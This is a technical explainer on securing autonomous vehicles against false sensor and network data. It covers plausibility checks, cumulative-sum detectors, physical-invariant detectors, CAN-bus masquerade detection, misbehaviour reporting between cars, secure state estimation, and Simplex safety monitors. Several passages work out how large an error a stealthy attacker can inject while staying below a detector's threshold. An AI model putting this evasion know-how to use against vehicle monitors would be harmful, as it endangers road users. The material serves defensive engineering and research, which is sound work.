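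A missing message can delay one node after another. According to Autoware, if one of its nodes runs on a timer and doesn't yet have an input it needs, the node skips that round and tries again at the next tick. It publishes nothing in the skipped round, so the nodes that depend on it may have to wait too. If this stops messages on the command topic, the vehicle's timeout should bring the car to an emergency stop.

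A short timeout limits how far the car drives on an old command, but it also turns brief network faults into emergency stops. Suppose that 1% of commands fail to arrive in time, independently of each other. A car that stops after three missing commands in a row would make a needless stop about once every 8 hours of driving. Waiting for a fourth would reduce this to about once every 840 hours, but the car would drive for another 0.03 seconds before reacting, or 0.9 metres at 30 metres per second. Real faults tend to come in bursts, so needless stops would be more frequent. Carmakers need to measure how long the bursts last on their own networks before they choose the timeout.

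## How much can plausibility checks catch?

A false message can carry a valid credential, arrive on time, and still contradict the laws of motion, another sensor or the map. Plausibility checks test for these contradictions. The simplest take one line of code and mostly catch accidental errors, while the most demanding require a model of the car or a second source of information. None can detect a false message that is consistent with all the information available to the checking program.

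### Seven checks on one message

Suppose a car relies on its camera to find stop signs, as the QCar2 does. The detector publishes the distance to the next sign and the sign's height in the image ten times a second. The car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the sign is 25 metres away.

The subscriber should first check that the distance is a finite number. Haque and colleagues point out that the field can validly hold infinity as well as NaN. A rule that rejects distances below 0 or above 150 metres lets NaN through, as the steering limiter described earlier does, but a rule that accepts only distances from 0 to 150 metres stops it.

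The same rule also checks the physical range, so it rejects a sign at −3 metres or 5,000 metres and catches some unit errors. If a program sends 25 metres as 25,000 millimetres, the value fails, but if it sends 82 feet, the value passes and the car uses a distance more than three times the real one. Confusion of units or coordinates is one of 18 classes of weakness that Haque and colleagues defined for driving software, and one of six that they could not turn into rules for automatic code checkers. Language models did better at finding weak spots in Autoware, locating up to 76% of the 46 known ones, but developers still have to decide which checks each field needs.

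A rate-of-change check compares each message with the one before it. If the car's top speed is 50 metres per second, the distance to a fixed sign can't change by more than 5 metres in a tenth of a second, so a jump from 25 to 40 metres in that time fails the check. A slow drift passes. So does a false sign that appears suddenly, because the first message about a sign has no earlier one to be compared with. The car can't reject everything that appears suddenly, since a real sign may come into view from behind a lorry.

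Fields within one message can also contradict each other. A sign H metres tall at a distance of Z metres has a height of fH/Z pixels in the image, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 0.75 metres tall measures 30 pixels at 25 metres and 19 pixels at 40 metres. A message that gives 40 metres and 30 pixels for this sign therefore has an error in at least one field. Checking for such contradictions catches a fault that affects only one field, but not a detector that mistakes a red advertisement for a stop sign, because the detector will still publish a matching height and distance.

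A model of the car's motion is stricter than a rate limit because it predicts a value instead of setting a maximum change. If the detector is stuck on an old image and keeps reporting 25 metres, its readings pass the rate limit, but the wheel speed implies that the next two should be 24 and 23 metres. The model still accepts a sign that doesn't exist if the reported distance shrinks at the right pace. A false wheel speed can also make the model reject a true distance.

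A second sensor can expose an imaginary sign, because if the camera detects a sign on a post, the LiDAR should receive reflections from the same place. But a printed copy of a stop sign on a real post passes this check, because both sensors measure it correctly. A disagreement between the sensors doesn't alone show which one is at fault, so working out the car's true situation takes further reasoning.

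Finally, the car can compare the signs it detects with the map and with earlier drives. The map shows whether a junction has a stop line, so the car can notice that an expected sign is missing or that a sign has appeared in the middle of a motorway. However, this check raises a false alarm at every new or temporary sign, such as those at roadworks. The car also needs its own position to find the right place on the map, so if that position is false, it will compare the sign with the wrong junction.

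### Residuals and the cumulative-sum test

Checks against a prediction produce a number called the residual, which is the measured value minus the predicted one:

r = measured − predicted

The simplest test raises an alarm whenever the size of the residual, |r|, exceeds a limit. It has no memory, so it treats a brief camera error and the tenth error in a row in the same way. The cumulative-sum test, usually shortened to CUSUM, keeps a running score S:

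S(new) = max(0, S(old) + |r| − b)

Here b is an allowance for ordinary error. The score grows when the residual is larger than b and shrinks when the residual is smaller, but never falls below zero. When the score exceeds a threshold, τ, the test raises an alarm and resets the score to zero. Engineers set b above the average residual in normal driving so that ordinary errors don't make the score climb steadily.

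For the stop sign, suppose the allowance is 0.1 metres and the threshold is 0.5 metres. The car moves 1 metre between checks, so the predicted distance is the last reported distance minus 1 metre. The last distance reported before the table begins was 25 metres.

| Check | Predicted (m) | Reported (m) | Residual (m) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24.00 | 24.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 23.05 | 23.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
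| 3 | 22.45 | 22.45 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 21.45 | 21.75 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 20.75 | 21.05 | 0.30 | 0.60, alarm |

No single residual reaches 0.5 metres, so a test that used the same threshold but checked each residual separately would not have raised an alarm. By the fifth check, the sign is 20 metres away and the reported distance is 1.05 metres too long.

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) compared the two kinds of test in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*. Their main testbed was a room-sized water-treatment plant, not a vehicle, but the same statistics apply to both. They set each test's threshold to give a 1% chance of a false alarm. Both tests detected a crude falsification of an acidity sensor. When a pump kept running while its status messages showed it as off, only the test with memory raised an alarm. Most of the earlier detectors they reviewed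 used tests without memory.

### Why small errors can pass

If the residual never exceeds the allowance, the score stays at zero however long the error lasts. A larger allowance lets more such errors through, while a smaller one triggers more false alarms from ordinary noise. The designer can't eliminate these undetected errors completely, because engineers can't predict a vehicle's motion perfectly. *SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020), a paper on detecting false sensor data in drones and cars, notes that a vehicle would not need sensors if they could.

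The designer can work out how large the gap is. As long as there has been no alarm after n checks, the sizes of the residuals can't add up to more than

n × b + τ

In the example, each prediction starts from the last reported distance, so the errors add up, and their largest possible total is also the largest possible error in the distance. Stopping from 10 metres per second takes about 5 seconds, or 50 checks. The reported distance could be wrong by up to 50 × 0.1 + 0.5 = 5.5 metres without triggering an alarm, which is enough for the car to stop well inside the junction.

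By the same formula, halving the threshold lowers the limit only to 5.25 metres, while halving the allowance lowers it to 3 metres. But the allowance has to stay above the ordinary residual, so reducing it requires a more accurate prediction. Comparing signs with the map also limits the error. If the car accepts a sign only within 1 metre of its mapped position, and the car's own position is correct to 10 centimetres, the error can't exceed about 1.1 metres however long the false reports continue, because they don't change the map.

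A detection rate can therefore be misleading, because it depends on who chooses the test data. Urbina and colleagues easily detected all the random falsehoods in their first experiments, which would be a detection rate of 100%. Against an adversary who knows the model and the threshold, and keeps the false values below that threshold, the same detector would by definition have a rate of 0%.

They proposed measuring the largest effect that such an adversary can have on the physical system without raising an alarm, and plotting it against the average time between false alarms. For a car, the effect might be how many metres it travels past a stop line or drifts towards the next lane. A good detector keeps the undetected effect small with few false alarms. In one part of the water plant, the cumulative-sum test could prevent a tank from overflowing with one false alarm every 170 minutes. The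 test without memory could do so only at thresholds that caused many false alarms.

The quality of the prediction also mattered. In the part of the plant that controls acidity, the most detailed of three models kept the water above the damaging level for more than five minutes, while the other two kept it there for less than three. None could do so indefinitely, so a detector of this kind mainly gives another safeguard time to act.

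### Detectors that model the vehicle

In a survey of attack detection for autonomous vehicles, Akowuah and Kong define a physical invariant as a property of a system that always holds because the system follows the laws of physics. For example, a car that steers left at speed has to turn left unless it is skidding.

SAVIOR turns this into a detector. For cars, Quinonez and colleagues use a simplified model with one front wheel and one rear wheel. If v is the speed, δ the steering angle, and l₁ and l₂ the distances from the car's centre of gravity to the front and rear axles, the car should turn at the rate

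v sin β / l₂, where β = arctan(l₂ tan δ / (l₁ + l₂))

At 10 metres per second, with a steering angle of 5 degrees and both distances equal to 1.4 metres, this gives about 18 degrees per second. If the gyroscope, which measures rotation, reads 5 degrees per second, at least one of the values is wrong or the tyres have lost grip.

Quinonez and colleagues fitted the model to recordings of normal operation. While the vehicle is moving, a Kalman filter predicts the next sensor values, and a cumulative-sum test tracks how far the measured values differ from the predictions. The team tested this on a drone and on a model car that followed a line with its camera. When they shifted the line's reported position by half a metre, the alarm came 0.1 seconds later. That is fast, but half a metre is a large error for a model car.

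On the drone, SAVIOR detected close to 100% of false gyroscope readings with a false-alarm rate below 2%. An earlier detector, which used a simpler linear model and restarted its score every three seconds, had a false-alarm rate of about 40% at a similar detection rate. Results on the model car were similar. Quinonez and colleagues also measured the largest effect an attack could have without being detected. When false altitude readings stayed below the alarm threshold for 20 seconds, the drone crashed with the earlier detector. With SAVIOR, it drifted slowly from its altitude and recovered afterwards.

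The detector used only about 5% of processor time on the drone and 2% on the car, but it has more serious limits. It needs at least one genuine signal that conflicts with the falsified ones, so Quinonez and colleagues exclude an adversary who can falsify every sensor and actuator signal. This limit matters more for spoofed messages than for sensor spoofing, because a single compromised computer may handle many signals. The detector also has to run where the compromised software can't alter it.

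Unusual conditions can make the model's predictions wrong even when there is no attack. In simulation, SAVIOR raised false alarms when gusts of wind moved the drone in ways that its commands did not explain. Adding a wind sensor helped. A car would have similar problems with a heavy trailer, a steep hill or ice, which change how it responds to the pedals and the steering wheel.

Abdo, Malek and colleagues likewise observe that limited prediction accuracy can leave room for an attacker. Tsai and colleagues add that a poor model of normal behaviour can produce many false alarms, many missed attacks, or both. Their detector for the QCar combines equations of motion with machine learning, and they tested it by blinding the depth camera. This usefully tests whether the car notices a lost sensor, but a blinded camera is much easier to detect than one whose data is slightly wrong.

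Some signals allow far better predictions. GPS World describes a detector for false satellite signals that uses motion sensors to predict the antenna's position and, from that, the phase of the satellite's carrier wave. Under an open sky, the prediction agrees with the genuine signal to within millimetres, so the detector can use a very small allowance for error. The check protects only the receiver's input, so a compromised program further along could still replace the position the receiver calculates.

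### Checks on detected objects

A few equations describe the car's own motion. Other road users are harder to predict, because a pedestrian may stop, turn round or start to run. Detectors for false objects therefore check for looser patterns.

*That Person Moves Like a Car* presents PercepGuard, which checks whether an object's movement fits its label. If the camera software labels something a person but its track looks like a car's, the label is probably wrong. PercepGuard also uses the self-driving car's speed, which makes it harder to deceive. It detected 99% of wrong labels from adversaries who knew about the defence, with a false-positive rate of 5%. In physical experiments with displayed and projected patterns, it detected 96% on average. But it only compares the label with the movement, so it would not flag a fake person that moves like a real one.

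*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) proposes detecting false objects by predicting where objects should be from their earlier motion and comparing the prediction with what the LiDAR software now detects. A vehicle that suddenly appears on open road fails the comparison. The paper leaves to future work false objects that persist over consecutive frames, which are the ones a tracker is most likely to accept.

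*ADoPT* (2023) criticises methods of this kind for starting from processed detections, because the detection software may already have lost small objects such as pedestrians and cyclists and can add its own errors. ADoPT therefore checks whether the raw LiDAR points are consistent over time. This check doesn't depend on the object detector, so it can still work against spoofed messages if an attacker has taken over the detector but not the LiDAR driver.

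Two systems from 2024 combine more kinds of evidence. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024) designed PhyScout to check whether sensor data is consistent across space and time while the vehicle is running. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) developed PhySense, which represents the objects in a scene and the relations between them as a graph, then uses a statistical model called a conditional random field to find the most coherent interpretation of the whole scene. They ran the computations in parallel so that the defence would keep up with the car's control loop, and tested it on recorded data and in real driving. They report that it also resisted adversaries who adapted to it.

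All these methods rely on the difficulty of making a false object both accurate and steady. Zhang, Luo and colleagues conclude that consistency checks work because many sensor attacks lack one quality or the other, and that they work best outdoors, where a rich scene contains many facts to compare. High detection rates against lasers or printed patterns don't carry over to a compromised detector, because it avoids much of this difficulty. When Shen and colleagues tested forged data directly on a robot arm, four statistical detectors missed between 87% and 100% of the forged telemetry.

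### Vehicle physics on the CAN bus

On the CAN bus, content checks matter most against masquerade attacks, which timing checks miss. Content checks can compare many signals on the bus. For example, braking should change the wheel speeds, which other control units also report.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) use such relations in *ATHENA*. Carmakers keep their message formats secret, so ATHENA analyses how the bytes change without trying to work out which ones mean speed or steering. It groups message identifiers that have the same sending period, sorts the changes in each identifier's data into typical patterns, and searches for patterns in different identifiers that often occur together. It builds rules from these combinations, and engineers remove the redundant or meaningless ones.

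This search takes a lot of computing power, so it runs on a remote server. The car downloads the finished rules and only has to check its messages against them. A small neural network in the car learns the normal sending times and produces a second set of rules for cruder attacks. Wang and colleagues found that ATHENA clearly outperformed earlier detectors on a public set of real-car recordings that includes masquerades.

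Rules learned from recorded drives are easier to inspect than a neural network's output, but they may not hold in situations that were never recorded. If nobody made an emergency stop while recording, a rule could fit every recording and still raise a false alarm during an emergency stop, when a false alarm is most dangerous. Developers therefore need recordings of hard braking, skids and faulty parts as well as ordinary trips.

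A newer detector, PhantoMasq, represents a stretch of CAN traffic as a graph of which identifiers follow which, with simple statistics about the messages. A neural network then classifies the whole graph as normal or false. *Phantom of the Masquerade* reports an average AUC between 0.831 and 0.999 for five types of masquerade. The AUC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen false sample a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At 0.831, the detector scores the normal sample as more suspicious in about one pair in six.

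How hard a masquerade was to detect depended on how often the genuine message is normally sent and how far the false value was from the true one. The size of that difference also limits the cumulative-sum test. A large false change in speed conflicts with many other signals, while a small one may look like noise. An AUC summarises performance over all possible thresholds, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a car would have at the threshold its maker chose. Koltai and colleagues also got poor results when they moved detectors from one car to another, which is a further reason for caution.

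### What a false-alarm rate means on the road

A car runs plausibility checks so often that even a very small chance of error produces frequent false alarms. A check that runs 10 times a second runs 36,000 times an hour. If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, the car will average 3.6 false alarms an hour, or one about every 17 minutes. If the car ran seven separate checks at that rate and any of them could raise the alarm, it would average about 25 an hour.

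At 10 checks a second, a car runs 36 million checks in 1,000 hours of driving. To average one false alarm in that time, each check would need a false-alarm probability of 1 in 36 million. Few published experiments include enough normal driving to measure a probability that low. Even in a 1,000-hour test, a single false alarm would be weak evidence of the true rate.

The practical meaning of a published false-alarm rate depends on how often the detector makes a decision. If SAVIOR's upper figure of 2% applied separately to each of 10 checks a second, it would mean 720 false alarms an hour. If it applied to a whole trip, it would mean one false alarm in 50 trips. PercepGuard's 5% might be tolerable if the car only has to recheck one object, but on a street with 20 tracked objects it would wrongly flag one of them on average. Urbina and colleagues therefore prefer to state the expected time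 between false alarms, which anyone can interpret without knowing the decision rate.

Waiting for a second suspicious result prevents fewer false alarms than it seems to, because false results, like network faults, tend to come in bursts. If false results were independent, two in a row would occur about once in 2,800 hours. But if half of them were followed by another, for example in heavy rain, the car would still have about 1.8 false alarms an hour.

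False alarms are a bigger problem when attacks are rare. If a car faces one real attack in 10,000 hours of driving, a detector that never misses an attack but raises 3.6 false alarms an hour will raise 36,000 false alarms for that one true alarm. An alarm is therefore not proof of an attack, and a car that made an emergency stop each time would be more dangerous than one without the detector. How strongly the car should react depends on how much other evidence supports the alarm.

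### False messages from other cars

Cars with suitable radios can broadcast their position, speed and direction, typically about 10 times a second, so that other cars can react to a vehicle they can't see. The sending car signs each message and the receiving car checks the certificate, but a car with a broken satellite receiver or a dishonest owner can still send a false position with a valid certificate.

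Many of the same plausibility checks apply to messages from other vehicles. A receiver can reject a car that reports a speed of 400 km/h, moves 50 metres between two messages, or occupies the same space as another vehicle. *Safeguarding connected autonomous vehicle communication* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, is too optimistic in suggesting physical invariants like SAVIOR's to verify the authenticity of data from other vehicles. These invariants can show that a reported movement is physically possible, but an invented car can also move in a physically possible way. Moreover, Quinonez and colleagues tested SAVIOR on a vehicle's own signals, where the detector knows the commands to the motors or the steering.

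A receiver can't predict what another driver is about to do. Over a tenth of a second this hardly matters, because even braking at 10 metres per second squared puts a car only ½ × 10 × 0.1² = 0.05 metres from where it would have been at constant speed. If messages are missing for a full second, the difference grows to 5 metres, so the plausibility check has to accept a much wider range of positions.

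The receiver's own sensors provide the best test. If a certified message puts a stationary car 60 metres ahead and the LiDAR has a clear view of empty road there, the message is almost certainly false. But the messages are most useful when something such as a lorry or a building blocks the view, and then the sensors can't check them.

Other vehicles may have a better view. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe defences in which several vehicles compare their data to find false positions or objects, but these depend on good communication and on assumptions about whom to trust. Tsai and colleagues point out that such comparisons fail when no other vehicle is within radio range. Relying on the number of senders that agree is also risky, because cars change pseudonyms to protect privacy and one car may hold several valid certificates at once. Several apparent senders may therefore be the same car.

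Misbehaviour detection systems deal with senders of false messages both locally and centrally. The receiving car can immediately ignore a suspicious message or give it less weight. It can also report the sender to a central authority, with the signed messages as evidence. The signature is useful even when the content is false, because it ties the content to a certificate. The authority compares reports from many cars, since a single reporter may be mistaken or dishonest, and can then revoke the sender's certificates. Other cars check a revocation list and stop accepting the sender's messages. The authority can also refuse to issue new certificates and let the old ones expire.

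Neither measure is fast enough to prevent the first collision. The authority has to collect evidence, and the list has to reach cars that may be out of contact. If certificates last a week and the authority only refuses to renew them, a sender of false messages may hold a valid certificate for up to a week. Revocation also has to cover all of a vehicle's pseudonyms, or the sender can continue under another. This requires a way to link the pseudonyms, and designers have to restrict who can use it, because it would also allow someone to track the car.

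## When can a car work out its true state from partly false data?

A plausibility check can show that two messages contradict each other, but a moving car also has to decide which value to use. This involves three separate tasks: detecting that some data is false, identifying its source, and recovering the true value. A car can sometimes recover the true value without identifying the false source.

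### Two speed readings, then three

Suppose two sensors measure the car's speed, each with an error of at most 0.2 metres per second. Genuine readings then differ by at most 0.4. If one sensor reports 20.0 and the other 23.0, at least one reading is false, but the car can't tell which from these two readings alone.

If a third sensor reports 20.2 and at most one of the three readings is false, the false one must be 23.0, because if 23.0 were genuine, both of the others would be false. The car can also take the median, or middle value, which is 20.2. The median is always either a genuine reading or a value between two genuine readings, so its error is at most 0.2. The mean would be 21.1, and a single false reading can shift it by any amount.

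A false reading is harder to identify when its error is smaller. If the readings are 19.9, 20.2 and 20.5, the lowest and highest differ by 0.6, so one of them is false. The median is consistent with either, so the car can't tell which to reject. Whichever one is false, the median is still within 0.2 of the true speed.

All this fails if two of the three sensors falsely report 23.0. The table shows how many false readings a car can handle with more sensors, ignoring measurement error.

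| Independent speed sensors | Can detect a problem with up to | Can recover the speed with up to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 false | 0 false |
| 3 | 2 false | 1 false |
| 4 | 3 false | 1 false |
| 5 | 4 false | 2 false |

A car can detect false data if even one genuine reading contradicts it, but it can recover its true state only if genuine readings outnumber false ones. Adding a fourth sensor to three therefore doesn't help with recovery, because the car can still tolerate only one false reading.

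A reliable speed estimate is not enough to give a reliable position, because a constant error of 0.2 metres per second adds up to 12 metres in a minute.

### The 2q condition

Sensors that measure different quantities can't simply vote. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out what replaces the majority rule when a system's motion follows linear equations:

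x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t)

Here x is the state, such as position and speed, u is the commands, and y is the measurements. The matrices A and B describe the motion, and C describes what each sensor measures. The error e is zero for a genuine sensor and can be anything for a false one.

A state is observable if it is the only one that fits the measurements over some period and the known commands. A satellite receiver that reports 100 metres and then 102 metres a tenth of a second later makes both position and speed observable. A wheel-speed sensor alone doesn't make position observable, because a car travelling at 20 metres per second could be anywhere on the road.

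The state can be recovered despite any q false sensors exactly when it remains observable after removing any 2q sensors. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) state the theorem in this form in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*. Fawzi and colleagues prove an equivalent condition, that any two different states must produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. They compare this to error-correcting codes, where correcting q errors requires valid codewords to differ in more than 2q places.

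To see why the number is 2q, suppose two states produce the same readings at every sensor outside some set of 2q sensors. If half of that set reports what the first state would produce and the other half reports what the second would, either state explains the data with only q false sensors, so no algorithm can choose between them. Conversely, if two states each explain the data with at most q false sensors, then all but at most 2q sensors fit both states. If those remaining sensors make the state observable, the two states must be the same.

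Shoukry and Tabuada apply this to a simulated ground vehicle with one satellite receiver for position and two wheel sensors for speed. To recover from any one false sensor (q = 1), the vehicle's state must remain observable after any two sensors are removed. The receiver alone gives both position and speed, but the wheel sensors cannot give position. The vehicle can therefore recover from one false wheel sensor but not from a false receiver. A satellite position that is always 10 metres too far ahead still implies the right speed, so it agrees with the wheel sensors. With three independent position sources, the vehicle could recover from one of them being false.

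No system can recover from false data in half or more of its sensors. Fawzi and colleagues show that "almost all" linear systems can recover from false data in any number of sensors below half, such as two out of five. This is true of matrices with randomly chosen entries, but real vehicles are often exceptions. Shoukry and Tabuada's vehicle has five measurements, including two of rotation, and can't recover from even one false measurement unless it comes from a wheel sensor. Engineers have to test whether a car's actual set of sensors allows recovery, which they can do before the car drives.

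The theorem holds even if the adversary knows everything and can choose any false values. But it assumes that the set of sensors with falsified data doesn't change during the period, and that the equations of motion are exact.

### Noise, timing and computing cost

In *Design and Implementation of Attack-Resilient Cyberphysical Systems*, Pajic, Weimer and colleagues (2017) allow for measurement errors by letting the estimator accept any state that fits the data within a tolerance. They prove that the error in the estimated state stays bounded whatever the false values are, and that the bound grows in proportion to the noise and modelling errors.

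Poor timing adds to the error that the estimator must tolerate. At 30 metres per second, two exact position readings taken 20 milliseconds apart differ by 0.6 metres. Because the estimator has to tolerate that difference, it also has to tolerate a false position that is off by the same amount. Better-synchronised clocks therefore reduce the harm that undetected false data can do.

In simulations of 100 systems with ten state variables and five sensors, the largest errors were almost 20% of the calculated bound. The false values were random, so these small errors don't mean that the bound is too cautious. For systems with one to three state variables, Pajic and colleagues found cases where the error equalled the bound.

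Two 2026 papers extend these guarantees. *Secure estimator design for Lur'e-type systems with nonuniformly and synchronously sampled measurements* proves an error bound that doesn't depend on the false values, for a class of nonlinear systems whose measurements arrive at irregular times. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* gives engineers a way to check in advance whether the error bound a system uses in normal operation is enough to keep it safe under attack.

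The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of sensors. The exact method searches for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the data, which is NP-hard in general. With five sensors, two of them false, there are 10 groups of three to test, but with 25 sensors, 12 of them false, there are 5.2 million groups of 13. A car with a handful of position sources can run the search.

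Fawzi and colleagues also propose a faster method, which minimises the total size of the disagreements instead of the number of sensors that disagree. For three speed readings, the exact method amounts to a majority vote and the faster one to the median. With more complicated sensor sets, the faster method can fail where the exact one succeeds. Shoukry and Tabuada's algorithms ran about ten times faster than this faster method in simulations with 25 sensors.

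### Turning vehicles and several plausible states

A turning car doesn't follow linear equations, because its change in position depends on the sine and cosine of its heading. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) proved the same 2q condition for one class of nonlinear systems. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) showed that the condition is also sufficient for a wider class, including systems whose equations are only approximate.

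In the approximate case, suppose that the sensors left after removing any 2q can place the state within a distance δ of an estimate. Every state the method accepts is then within 4δ of the true state, because the two states lie in overlapping regions of radius δ. If δ is 0.2 metres, the error can reach 0.8 metres, which is all the room the car in the earlier steering example had on each side of its lane. This bound applies to the state at the start of the measurement period, and the error can grow as the model projects that state forward to the present.

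With fewer sensors, several states may remain plausible, and the method then looks for a command that is safe for all of them. Tan, Ong and colleagues simulated a vehicle with five measurements, two of them false, which left too few genuine ones to guarantee recovery. The vehicle stayed inside its permitted strip with the method and left it without. But a command that is safe for every plausible state may not exist, for example if one plausible position requires steering left and another requires steering right. Engineers generally can't rule this out in advance.

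In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) tested a linear version on a real drone running ROS 2. They falsified position data between the navigation software and the controller in four ways. With an ordinary safety filter, the drone left its 6-by-6-metre area in three of the four cases. With the new filter, it stayed within the area or returned to it.

The drone had two flight controllers with separate sensors, but in these flights the second set of readings was an exact copy of the first. The experiment therefore tested the calculation but not whether two navigation systems would be independent. The calculation's guarantee also covers only one false value out of eight, while a compromised navigation computer could falsify all four values it supplies.

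### Why driving is harder

A car may have many sensors but few that measure the quantity in doubt. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) lists what typical sensors measure: position for satellite receivers, rotation for gyroscopes, and heading for magnetometers. *Distributed control under compromised measurements* (2020), which studies vehicles driving in a line, points out that even completely trustworthy radars or cameras can't provide a vehicle's absolute position if they measure only the distance to the vehicle ahead and its relative speed.

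Sources of the same quantity can also differ in precision. Zhang, Luo and colleagues note that self-driving cars rely heavily on fusion because they need to know their position within the lane. If a car rejects a false LiDAR position, it may have to rely on much less precise sources, and then it might not know its position well enough to stay in the lane.

The 2q theorem is harder to apply to other road users because it uses equations of motion to combine measurements from different moments, and no equation predicts what a pedestrian will do. Old measurements soon lose their value, so enough independent sensors have to observe the pedestrian at almost the same time. With a camera, a LiDAR and a radar, the car could reject one false source by majority vote, but only where all three can detect the pedestrian. The equations are imperfect even for the car itself. In the survey *Resilience and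 Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bulusu warns that real noise and changing dynamics often depart from the assumptions behind theoretical guarantees.

Independence may be the hardest requirement to meet. A car might get its position, speed and heading from three sensors on three topics, but if one computer reads all the sensors and publishes all the messages, anyone who controls that computer can falsify all three consistently. The three topics then count as one source. Engineers can adapt the theorem by grouping data that could become false together. The car can work out its true state despite one compromised group only if that state remains observable after any two groups are removed.

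Copied data, such as the fields that Apollo's modules copy from other messages, doesn't count as an additional source. LiDAR and camera localisation may also depend on the same stored map, so an error in that map could cause errors in both.

Shared parts also make ordinary faults more likely to coincide. If three position sources each fail independently 1% of the time, two or more fail together about 0.03% of the time. If all three also depend on a computer that fails 0.1% of the time, that rises to about 0.13%. Tsai and colleagues recommend using different algorithms and models as well as different sensors, so that a single weakness is less likely to affect them all.

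*On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (2021) assumes that an adversary who attacks a sensor can change only that sensor's measurements. Authentication using separate credentials with narrow permissions helps to enforce this assumption, provided that one compromised computer doesn't hold them all.

Pajic and colleagues note that an adversary who falsifies commands to the actuators may still take control of the car, even if the car estimates its own state accurately.

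### Satellite positions in recorded drives

Recent work on car localisation has made more progress on detection than on recovery. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) compares the distance travelled according to satellite positioning (GNSS, which includes GPS) with the distance according to onboard motion sensors. Each position in a gradual attack may look plausible by itself, so a neural network tracks how the difference develops. On two of three sets of real driving data, it had F1 scores of 95% and 98%, the best of the models compared. In one set, it detected both changes from normal to false data within four samples, but two changes are too few to establish how quickly it usually responds.

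*GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) shows how far sensors can disagree without any spoofing. In normal data from a Honda research vehicle, the largest differences between the satellite data and the in-vehicle sensors were 1.79 metres in displacement and 2.91 metres per second in speed. The detector uses these values as thresholds. A false displacement of 1.5 metres would fall below the displacement threshold, although it is almost twice the room that the car in the earlier example has on each side within its lane.

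A front camera can provide further evidence. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) compares the camera's view and the car's motion with the manoeuvre implied by the satellite positions, using an AI model that interprets images. If those positions show a left turn while the camera shows the car driving straight on, at least one source is false. The researchers recorded drives on public roads in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, and added false positions to the recordings afterwards.

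These detectors look for false satellite data, so they treat the car's other sensors as genuine. If a compromised computer falsified the wheel speeds instead, a detector that compares only wheel speeds and satellite data could find the same mismatch and wrongly flag the satellite data as false.

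## What keeps a safety monitor sound when the network is compromised?

A safety monitor is a simple component that can block or replace commands from the main driving software. Engineers call it sound if it lets no unsafe command through as long as its stated assumptions hold. One common assumption is that the data it reads is true. On a compromised network, an attacker can send false data to the monitor and the driving software at the same time.

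Suppose the planner and the safety monitor both subscribe to the topic that carries the list of detected objects. If a spoofed message omits a lorry standing in the lane ahead, the planner receives no input that would make it brake. The monitor compares the planned path with the same list, finds no conflict, and lets the command through. Engineers may have proved that the monitor's code is correct, but the proof covers only what the code does with its input. Filters that rely on an estimated position or speed have the same weakness. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* notes that a sensor attack might deactivate such a filter without triggering an anomaly detector.

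Al-Eryani (2026) proves in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* that better software can't remove this weakness. If an adversary controls enough of the monitor's inputs, a safe situation and an unsafe one can produce the same data, as in the argument for the 2q condition. The monitor must then either miss some unsafe situations or interrupt some safe ones. Al-Eryani studies mobile-phone networks, but the proof applies to any system that follows linear equations, as long as the main controller can bring the system into the hidden unsafe state.

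### The Simplex pattern

Nobody knows how to verify the large neural networks that interpret a car's sensor data. The Simplex architecture, described in *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021), addresses a similar problem in controllers. A complex, unverified controller drives in normal conditions, and a backup that is simple enough to verify runs alongside it. A switching rule gives control to the backup when the car reaches the edge of the region from which the backup can always recover. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, in which a second controller based on the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

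The backup can recover from only some of the states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A car travelling towards a wall at 15 metres per second from 10 metres away has hit nothing, but no controller can stop it in time. Al-Eryani says that confusing the recoverable states with the states in which nothing has gone wrong yet is a common error in applied work.

Simplex was designed to handle faulty controllers, and it normally assumes that the vehicle state it receives is correct. Jackson and colleagues point out that in the standard form only the controller has a verified counterpart. The software that turns raw sensor data into positions and obstacles has none, so the safety argument depends on that software being correct. In a self-driving car, it is usually more complicated and error-prone than the controller. Bulusu's survey, *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), likewise says that Simplex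 does not address sensor spoofing or timing faults, even when the backup runs on isolated hardware.

### A monitor with its own LiDAR

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, gave the monitor a sensor that the untrusted software could not access directly. They used a small rover whose single computer board ran two virtual machines. One contained the camera, the internet connection and the neural network that drove the rover. The other contained the monitor and the backup controller, and only it could access the LiDAR and the interface that sends commands to the motors. A hypervisor, the software layer that divides hardware between virtual machines, enforced this separation. One one-way memory buffer carried LiDAR distances to the neural network, and another carried the network's speed and turning requests back.

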